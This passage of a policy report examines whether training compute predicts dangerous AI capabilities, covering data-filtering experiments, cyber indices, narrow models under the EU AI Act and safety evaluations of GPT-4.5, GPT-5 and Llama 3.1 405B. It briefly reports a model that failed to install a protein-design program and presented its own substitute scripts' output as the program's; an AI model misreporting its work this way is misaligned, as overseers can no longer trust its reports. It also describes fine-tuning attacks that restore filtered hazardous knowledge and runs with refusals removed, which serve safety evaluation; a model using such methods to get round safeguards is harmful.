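| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

On the harder version, the filtered model scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and its general ability hardly changed. One of the milder filters removed almost as much hazardous knowledge and left the average score for general ability slightly higher than with no filter. A regulator looking only at training compute could not have told these models apart.

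The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, the models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within several hundred steps. The protection is still modest in absolute terms, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The researchers think a real attacker would have difficulty finding good text to train on; making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

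The experiment has important limits. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the harder test, so the filter didn't have much knowledge to remove. The questions test knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make anything. The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer, as a search engine might provide. An additional safeguard prevented that, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. This is the clearest evidence that the factors aren't independent. A factor close to zero in a closed-book test may be much larger in use. The researchers point out, however, that a person who can search for the passage has less need of the model.

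In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual medical words and phrases out of training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored near chance on two medical exams, with little loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents instead had the effect of only a 30-fold cut in compute.

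Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger models. If the factor of 7,000 held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, its medical knowledge would match that of an ordinary model trained with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. But nobody has tested filtering near 10^26 FLOP, and the largest experiment used about 1/3,000 of that.

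Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did. This experiment also used a small model and a harmless subject.

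### Removing cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Before publishing the model in autumn 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse but kept the general programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model received a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run its own code. The programs included the Linux kernel, and their usual defences were switched on.

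Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that a version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, but an attacker would still succeed four times out of five. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, but comparing it with the new model doesn't hold compute constant, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute. The 9.5-point gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the effect of removing the data. Moonshot has not published their training compute, though it was probably similar.

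UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the cuts had little practical effect. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before, the released model did about as well as an Anthropic model that was among the best at hacking in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Filtering did much less here than in the biology experiment, probably for two reasons. First, Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which presumably retained what it had learned about security in its first training run, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Second, the experiments targeted different kinds of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and not on general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw)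 needs some specialist facts, but much of the work is ordinary programming and debugging, skills that Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep.

### An index of hacking ability

If a dangerous ability always rose in step with general ability, a regulator could track the general level and infer the danger. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, an index of hacking ability, gives some evidence that it doesn't. It adapts the method of the general index, whose S-shaped curve has this basic form:

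Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fits these curves to the models' scores. This can put models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, if enough of the benchmarks overlap.

The cyber version combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI adjusts some scores because not every task is possible. One benchmark, ExploitGym, tests models on 898 flaws, but its designers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the attack in question. Epoch AI therefore gives a full score for exploiting 65% of the flaws, or about 584. A model that exploits 292 would score 50%, which means its ability would equal the benchmark's difficulty.

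Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that hacking ability had followed since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also placed the newer GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also substantially beat the trend in the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, which UK AISI had estimated in February 2026 to be doubling every 4.7 months.

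These results show that a dangerous ability can jump above its past trend. They are weaker evidence that it diverged from general ability, because the trend plots hacking ability against release date. If Mythos Preview was also unusually good at everything else, its hacking ability may have been about what its general ability would predict. Comparing each model's cyber score with its score on the general index would test this directly.

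An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave to companies in April was much better. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much training separated the two, but they are versions of one model, so compute thresholds set at powers of ten would probably treat them alike.

Hacking also involves several distinct abilities. The index mainly measures how well a model exploits known flaws, and Mythos Preview clearly advanced there. Its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

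### Does general ability bring danger with it?

The opposing view is that these separations are temporary or superficial, and that a sufficiently capable general-purpose model will have the dangerous capabilities too. CTC Sentinel argues that a model that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives, because both draw on the same competence. On this view, only safeguards or restrictions on access make a frontier model harmless.

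Some statistical evidence links hazardous knowledge to training compute. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' WMDP scores with their general ability and training compute. Hazardous biology knowledge had a correlation of 0.875 with general ability and 0.911 with compute, and the pattern was similarly strong for chemistry and computer security. These correlations are high for a proxy considered crude. However, WMDP measures knowledge, which is the condition for danger most likely to increase with compute, and the correlations describe models whose developers left hazardous text in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed that text and broke the link, at least in a small model without a search engine.

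The argument is strongest for hacking. According to Maier, Moonshot found that its model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew, although the aim was not to teach it to hack and only some of the tasks involved security. Removing the security data left most of the ability in place, as one would expect if it came mainly from general programming skill. A developer who builds an excellent programming model should therefore expect it to be good at hacking too.

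The evidence for biology is mixed. Specific facts matter more there, and developers can withhold them without making the model noticeably worse at other things. But a model that reasons well and can search the scientific literature may recover much of what was withheld, and a better reasoner should recover more. The experiments can't settle this because the models they used were too small to reason well. The argument about chemistry is plausible but has even less evidence behind it, since nobody has published a similar experiment comparing a frontier model with and without such facts.

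The argument that general ability brings dangerous knowledge and skill with it doesn't extend to harmful tendencies, which are a separate condition. It also doesn't apply to models built for one kind of task, because they have no general ability.

Where general ability does bring danger, whether a model stays harmless depends on decisions that its developer or a competitor can reverse. In July 2026 the strongest hacking models were available only through programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled, and Epoch AI judged that their effect on security had so far been mainly positive, probably for that reason. At about the same time, UK AISI estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind in hacking, and its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap has held. Restricting access to one model therefore gives defenders about half a year before a similarly capable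 model is available to everyone.

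## Large models built for a single kind of task

Models built for a single kind of task, such as weather forecasting, lack the general ability that could give them dangerous skills. This makes them the clearest candidates for large models that pose no anticipated danger, but very few are large by the standards of today's laws.

### How much compute they use

Epoch AI keeps a public list of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 of them, only seven of which learned from something other than language or text. A later edition of the list, *Compute-intensive models*, runs to March 2025. For kinds of task that neither source covers, the table uses rough calculations from training details that the developers published.

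| Kind of task | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Whisper (OpenAI, 2022) | 4 × 10^21 | None | Size and data |
| Weather | GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | 1 × 10^22 | None | Chip-hours |
| Translation | NLLB-200 (Meta, 2022) | 3 × 10^22 | None | Chip-hours |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | 8 × 10^22 | None | Chip-hours |
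| Image recognition | ViT-e (Google, 2022) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^23 | *Compute-intensive models* |
| The board game Go | AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) | Over 10^23 | 10^23 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Recommendation | HSTU (Meta, 2024) | Up to about 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Meta's comparison with GPT-3 |
| Video for robots and driving | Cosmos, 14-billion-parameter version (NVIDIA, 2025) | 6.2 × 10^24 | 10^23 | *Compute-intensive models* |

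The three chip-hour figures assume that the chips ran at half their peak speed, as in the European Commission's worked example of an image generator. GraphCast, for instance, took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which can each perform 275 trillion operations per second:

32 × (2.42 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

Even at full speed, the chips would have performed well under 10^23 operations. The Stable Diffusion figure is closer to that number and would exceed it if the chips had run at about 60% of their peak speed.

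Recommendation models look much larger by parameter count than by training compute. Meta's HSTU has 1.5 trillion parameters, almost nine times as many as GPT-3, but most of them are in lookup tables, and each recommendation uses only a few rows. Advertising models are probably similar, though the companies that run the biggest ones seldom publish their training compute.

None of the models in the table reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, let alone the American one. In *Compute-intensive models*, all 20 models above 10^25 FLOP are language models, although several also handle images or sound. Only one of them, xAI's Grok-3, is above 10^26. Of the next 29 largest, down to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, all but Cosmos are language models.

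Metabrain, which the oil company Saudi Aramco announced in 2024, is the closest thing to a single-task model above 10^25 FLOP. It has 250 billion parameters, and Aramco said it trained the model on seven trillion data points covering 90 years of company history. Epoch AI treats the data points as tokens and estimates the training compute at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. But a data point may not be a token. Metabrain is also a language model, so it is not strictly a single-task model even though it was trained on company records.

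The figure for Cosmos is also uncertain. NVIDIA used 10,000 H100 chips for three months to train a whole family of video models. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilisation, which gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the family, and assigns a fifth of that to this model. If the true share were a third, the model would be over the European threshold. The usual formula doesn't give a usable estimate. Multiplying six by the 14 billion parameters and the 9,000 trillion training tokens that NVIDIA reports gives 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times what the chips could have done at full speed, so the model can't have processed all those tokens. Epoch AI labels estimates like those for Metabrain and Cosmos "Likely", which means it expects them to be right within a factor of ten.

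Some larger single-task models may exist without appearing in the data. Rahman and colleagues listed another 86 models that might exceed 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had not confirmed enough details. Image, video and robotics models made up a larger share of these, and OpenAI's video generator Sora was one of them. Epoch AI also looked for lesser-known models above 10^25 FLOP, partly by checking scores on language benchmarks, which can't find models that produce no language. No single-task model is known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the true number that do is probably small. The most likely exceptions are recent video generators, since a model needs only 1.6 times the compute estimated for Cosmos to reach that threshold.

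One reason so few large models are built for a single kind of task is a shortage of data. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records, or about 57,000 snapshots taken six hours apart, and developers cannot collect more observations from past years. Another reason is that developers now train general-purpose models to do these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, recognises speech and generates images as well as holding a conversation. The two AlphaGo models were the first of any kind to pass 10^23 FLOP, but Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing model at that scale.

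### A weather model and a video generator

GraphCast takes in two snapshots of the world's weather, one current and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the snapshot for six hours ahead. Each snapshot has 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points, for quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights. For a ten-day forecast, the forecaster runs the model 40 times, feeding each prediction into the next run.

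GraphCast doesn't meet the first two of the six conditions for a catastrophe, because it has no knowledge of pathogens or software and can't carry out any step of an attack. More compute would improve its forecasts but wouldn't give it that knowledge or ability. Someone planning to release a toxic gas would want a wind forecast, but those are already public, so the model adds almost nothing to the risk.

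Cosmos takes in text, an image or a short clip and produces video of what might happen next. NVIDIA trained it on data that included 20 million hours of robotics and driving footage. If a user asked for a video of someone making a nerve agent, the model could at best produce convincing footage of a person in a laboratory. Training rewards the model for footage that looks right, and footage can look right even if the chemicals and quantities would not work. The video would not contain hazardous knowledge in a form that somebody could use.

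The argument is weaker for video generators than for weather models. Laboratory work involves manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and some newer video generators also produce speech, which could convey facts. A developer would have to test a video generator to find out how much it reveals about making weapons. GraphCast needs no such test, because a grid of temperatures and wind speeds cannot explain how to make a weapon.

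### The harms that remain

Single-task models can still do serious harm. Criminals clone voices to impersonate relatives or company executives and ask for money. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and governments use face recognition to follow their critics. None of this needs a large model. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, took less than 10^23 FLOP.

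Much of the harm also depends on how a model is used. Someone can use the same voice generator to dub a film with the actor's agreement or to defraud the actor's parents. Heim and Koessler favour rules on applications for harms of this kind, and would also keep training compute out of criminal and liability law. The EU AI Act has separate chapters on applications, which ban some practices, impose duties on high-risk uses and require transparency, whatever the size of the model. For instance, a company may not build a face-recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work generally has to disclose that it is artificial.

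The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold based on users rather than training compute for platforms that run recommendation models. Heim and Koessler point out that it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. A platform of that size can spread false information widely even with a modest model.

### The European definition of a general-purpose model

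The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer can't easily check either condition, and the European Commission considers it impossible to list all the relevant tasks. Its July 2025 guidelines therefore provide an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images from text or video from text. Language may be text or audio, and text includes computer code.

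The Commission singles out language as the most versatile type of output because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission includes them because their output can vary widely.

The compute figure is meant to correspond to a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the usual formula, such a model would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. An earlier draft used 10^22, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which universities and non-profit groups had built for research, did not represent the models that the law should cover. At least 201 models still reached the higher figure when the guidelines came out, and another 126 might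 have, according to Epoch AI counts reported by the technology news site The Stack.

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and its *General FAQ* describes the test for general-purpose models as "not an absolute rule". A model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can't do a wide range of tasks, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can.

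The guidelines illustrate the second kind of exception with hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the figure in the test. One of them transcribes speech. It meets the test because it generates text and was trained with more than enough compute, but the Commission concludes that "it is not actually a general-purpose AI model" if transcription is all it can do competently. It reaches the same conclusion about models that only turn text into speech, enlarge images, fill in missing parts of images, compose songs or make sound effects. It also excludes models for chess or video games and models for weather or other physical systems, which fail the test anyway if they generate no language, images or video.

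The image-enlarging example is slightly odd because the test covers models that make images from text, and an enlarger starts from another image. On a strict reading, the enlarger would also fail the test, though the result is the same.

All eight examples were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. That presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a model that can only transcribe speech, however much compute was used to train it. Large transcription models are therefore not false alarms of the EU threshold.

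The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to use its enforcement powers, which start on 2 August 2026. The Commission may revise the test as technology changes, and it has said that it might use benchmarks in future to judge whether a model is general-purpose. The version of the guidelines on its website is from 18 July 2025.

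### When a narrow model stops being narrow

In each of its examples, the Commission assumes that the model can do only a narrow set of tasks. A real developer has to establish this, and the model's intended purpose isn't enough evidence. Whisper is best known for transcription, but it can also identify languages and translate speech into English. Those tasks are still narrow, but a transcription model with a much stronger grasp of language might also answer questions about what it had heard. Its developer would have to test for such abilities before relying on the exemption.

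Cosmos produces only video, but it is a harder case because its videos can serve as predictions that guide machines. NVIDIA describes it as a "general-purpose world model" that others can fine-tune for their own robots and vehicles. A world model predicts what will happen next in some environment. A robot can use one to plan by predicting the result of each of several possible movements and making the one whose result is closest to its goal. It then observes what actually happened and repeats the process.

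Under the European test, Cosmos would probably count as general-purpose, since it can make video from text and was trained with about 60 times the required compute. The largest model in the table is therefore also the least clearly narrow. Other video generators also seem to be becoming more general. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Veo 3 could find routes through simple mazes and pick out objects in a scene without being trained specifically for those tasks.

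Planning gives Cosmos part of the ability to carry out many steps, which is one condition for causing a catastrophe. Cosmos still isn't capable of one, because it lacks hazardous knowledge, and a robot that moves boxes well is mainly a matter for machine safety rules. But once somebody uses a video generator to control a robot arm, it can no longer be called harmless on the grounds that it only makes pictures.

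Fine-tuning can also add an ability with little compute. NVIDIA's NVLM-D, also listed in *Compute-intensive models*, began as Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. NVIDIA attached an existing image-recognition model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. This extra training took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.8% of the original amount. The compute used for a modification is therefore a poor guide to how much the modification adds. Qwen2-72B was already a general-purpose model, however, so this example doesn't show that a narrow model can become general with as little compute.

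European rules nevertheless use compute for this purpose. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen2-72B, the threshold would be about 10^24 FLOP, some 40 times what NVIDIA used. The rule is meant to spare the many small firms that adapt existing models, and it seems sensible for most adaptations. But it assumes that the original model was already general-purpose and that its developer has met the main obligations. If the original was exempt as a narrow model, nobody has met them. A company that broadened such a model would presumably have to check the new version against the 10^23 FLOP test and the definition of a general-purpose model, though the FAQ doesn't cover this case.

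Even a model that stays narrow is harmless only if its one task is harmless. Programming is ordinarily a single kind of task, but a model that excels at it is likely to be good at hacking too, as Moonshot's experience with Kimi suggests. The Commission avoids this problem by treating code as text, and a strong programming model can do many different things anyway.

Single-task biology models are the clearest reason not to assume that a narrow model is safe. A model that designs proteins or DNA sequences may be unable to hold a conversation, write a program or plan an attack. But it could still help an expert make a pathogen more dangerous, and the expert can supply the other skills. President Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for such models. The Commission's guidelines don't include them in their examples or specify whether a string of DNA letters counts as text. Even if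 it does, a model that can only design sequences would be exempt for the same reason as one that can only transcribe speech.

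## Large general models that were tested and fell short of danger

The design of a weather model rules out help with a weapon. The design of a general-purpose language model rules out very little, so evidence that one is harmless has to come from tests and from what happens after release. Several of the largest models of 2023 to 2025 showed no clear sign of the feared capabilities when their developers looked for them. That can mean three different things:

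- The model lacks the capability. As released, it would fail even with its safeguards off and a skilled person drawing out its best work.
- The tests did not find the capability. The model may lack it, or the tests may have been too small or too unlike real use.
- Safeguards contain the capability. The model has it, or its developer can't rule that out, and refusals, monitoring or restricted access keep it from malicious users.

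A model is harmless in itself only if it lacks dangerous capabilities. Assessments can also differ by type of harm, since a model may be poor at hacking and good at virology.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the release, describes it as "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models already scored higher on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

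OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, and two estimates of it differ widely. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of each chip's peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

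The hardware estimate is more useful here because Epoch AI has better evidence about the chips and the training duration. Inferring compute from benchmark scores also assumes that capability follows compute, which is the point at issue. If GPT-4.5 performed badly for its size, the benchmark method would underestimate its compute. GPT-4.5 was therefore well over the European threshold and probably over the American one too.

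OpenAI rated the model in four areas, on a scale from low to critical:

| Area | Rating | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 85% on WMDP's biology questions; 18% on open questions about failed lab protocols |
| Persuasion | Medium | Talked another model into a payment in 57% of simulated cons |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Solved 53% of high-school, 16% of college and 2% of professional hacking challenges |
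| Autonomy | Low | 40% on tasks such as setting up a server, 38 points below OpenAI's web-browsing research assistant, deep research |

The clearest result is in hacking, where GPT-4.5 failed 98% of the professional challenges despite having standard hacking tools and 12 attempts at each. OpenAI warns that better prompting or software around the model could raise its scores, so they are lower bounds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an early version for only seven days and ran it with software designed for another model, o1. It estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person around 30 minutes. Better preparation would probably have improved both results, but a model that solves 2% of professional challenges is far from being capable of a catastrophic cyberattack. For hacking, GPT-4.5 was a false alarm because it was above the threshold but lacked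 the dangerous capability.

The biology results are harder to interpret. GPT-4.5's medium rating meant that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which OpenAI considered a limited risk because such people already know the field well. The model did better than most experts on multiple-choice questions, scoring 72% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge where a scientist at the 80th percentile of those tested scored 63%. But giving usable advice is much harder than choosing the right answer from a list, and when the model had to write its own answers about failed protocols, it scored 18%, compared with 42% for the median expert.

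OpenAI also asked detailed questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon. It tested one version before safety measures and the version it planned to release:

| Stage | Before safety measures | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | 25% | 0% |
| Acquiring it | 28% | 0% |
| Growing more of it | 59% | 0% |
| Preparing it for use | 0% | 0% |
| Releasing it | 19% | 0% |

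The zeros in the last column reflect refusals, so they don't measure what the model knew. The evidence about capability is in the first column, which shows patchy knowledge. Some gaps may be deliberate, since OpenAI had removed a small, targeted set of weapons-related material from the training data. None of these tests measured what a novice could achieve with the model's help, so the conclusion for biology should be only that the tests did not find the capability.

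GPT-4.5, the larger model, was clearly better than deep research at persuasion, but not at the skills that compute thresholds are mainly meant to address. In a game where one model has to trick another into using a secret word, GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, by contrast, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice this much help. But its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single one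 looked important.

The rating triggered extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent on ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent failed on 15 hard virology questions, as o3 did. Its improvement on the first set came from finding and combining sources rather than from knowing more biology.

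Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. In one of SecureBio's tests, the model couldn't install a protein-design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

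OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August, again as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3:

| Test | GPT-5 (reasoning) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

OpenAI had released o3 without a High rating but gave one to GPT-5, although the two models' measured abilities hardly differed. Either o3 was already capable enough to need the extra safeguards, or GPT-5 did not strictly need them. OpenAI's caution was sensible because people knew so little about what level of ability made the safeguards necessary.

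The verdict on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in biology is that safeguards contain their capability. The released GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's multi-step and long-form tests, but a version without refusals did substantially better than experienced people on the multi-step tests. Someone who saw only those refusals could easily conclude that the model was harmless.

OpenAI placed both models below its High threshold for hacking. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave GPT-5 three kinds of hacking challenge and used techniques meant to bring out its best performance. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, eight of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. So in August 2025, as far as anyone could tell, GPT-5 could not carry out catastrophic hacking. By July 2026, however, OpenAI had models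 whose hacking ability was far above the earlier trend, including some that broke into Hugging Face.

### What the comparison with GPT-5 shows

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. This estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

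Each full generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. If that pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI was badly disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

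OpenAI's model with more training compute got a lower rating in biology (Medium) than the one with less (High). The two models differ in several other ways, so this comparison is limited evidence about the effect of compute.

Reasoning training is the most important. GPT-4.5 did not have the kind that GPT-5 had, and adding it would have taken little compute compared with pre-training. OpenAI probably could have made GPT-4.5 much more capable this way, but Epoch AI thinks the experiments would have taken too long or cost too much. The medium rating therefore applies to the model OpenAI released, not to everything a developer could have built from it.

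Tools also differed, mainly for ChatGPT agent, whose advantage over o3 came from searching the literature. GPT-4.5's medium rating applied with safeguards in place, whereas the later High ratings described capability before safeguards and included a deliberate margin of caution. Under the rules summarised on the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. SecureBio also made its virology test harder by letting several options be correct, so GPT-4.5's 56% on the old version can't be compared with the later scores.

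Which of the two models used more compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. It expected OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. GPT-5 might therefore be the larger project under a broad count such as Casper and colleagues'.

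One comparison in the GPT-4.5 report avoids most of these problems because it uses test scores rather than precautionary ratings. GPT-4.5 scored below o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on most of the tests of dangerous skills. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and probably over the American compute threshold, while Epoch AI considers o3-mini likely to be under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP because of its size. Post-training still explains much of the difference in scores, but a regulator who looks only at compute can't correct for that.

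The reversal may have been temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B using nearly four times as much compute as the European threshold. Because Meta planned to publish the weights in July 2024, it couldn't rely on refusals to keep users safe. It therefore ran two studies with human participants to test whether the model would help an attacker more than the internet already did.

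In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant papers Meta had preloaded. Experts graded how each plan handled acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. They considered scientific accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the likelihood of success.

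*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the teams with Llama did not do significantly better than the teams without it. This was true for both the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would make chemical or biological attacks more likely.

Meta's study was more realistic than most of its time. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), most earlier biology benchmarks tested a model's knowledge with a single question. Meta's participants could ask follow-up questions, and their model had good tools. But Meta did not report how many teams took part or how large a difference the study could have missed. If the study was small, its non-significant result is compatible with a substantial effect. The participants also only wrote plans,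 so the study could not show whether Llama would help someone whose laboratory experiment had failed.

The hacking study is better documented. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, attempted two simulated attacks of similar difficulty. They had an hour for each and used only the internet for the first, then both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B for the second.

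| | Phases completed with Llama | Time per phase with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either attack. But the results varied so much between participants that the study could have detected only large effects. A true 22% improvement for novices would matter to a defender, and the study did not confirm it or rule it out. Everyone used Llama second, so practice from the first hour may have inflated its apparent benefit. But some participants were short of time or waited for the model to finish long answers, which may have reduced it.

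Meta also let Llama 3.1 405B attack a Windows computer by itself. In 23 runs, the model found open ports and network services but never gained access. If the runs were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 12%. Wan and colleagues had not tried several well-known ways of prompting a model to plan, and they warned that a user who fine-tuned Llama or built better software around it might get better results.

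In simulated phishing, the 405-billion-parameter model succeeded in 14% of attempts and the 70-billion-parameter model in 24%. More compute did not help here, but the smaller model also played the victim and judged the results, which may have favoured it.

Since the release, other developers have published fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody has publicly linked the model to a catastrophe. It is inconvenient to run, since Meta needed 16 chips across two machines at its original precision, though a determined group could rent them. Anyone who wants an open model for hacking now has much better options, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

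The tests of Llama 3.1 did not find the capability. The model never succeeded in the hacking tests, which comes close to showing that it lacked the capability in 2024. But because the weights are public, anyone can still add tools or training that Meta never tested.

### The argument from hindsight

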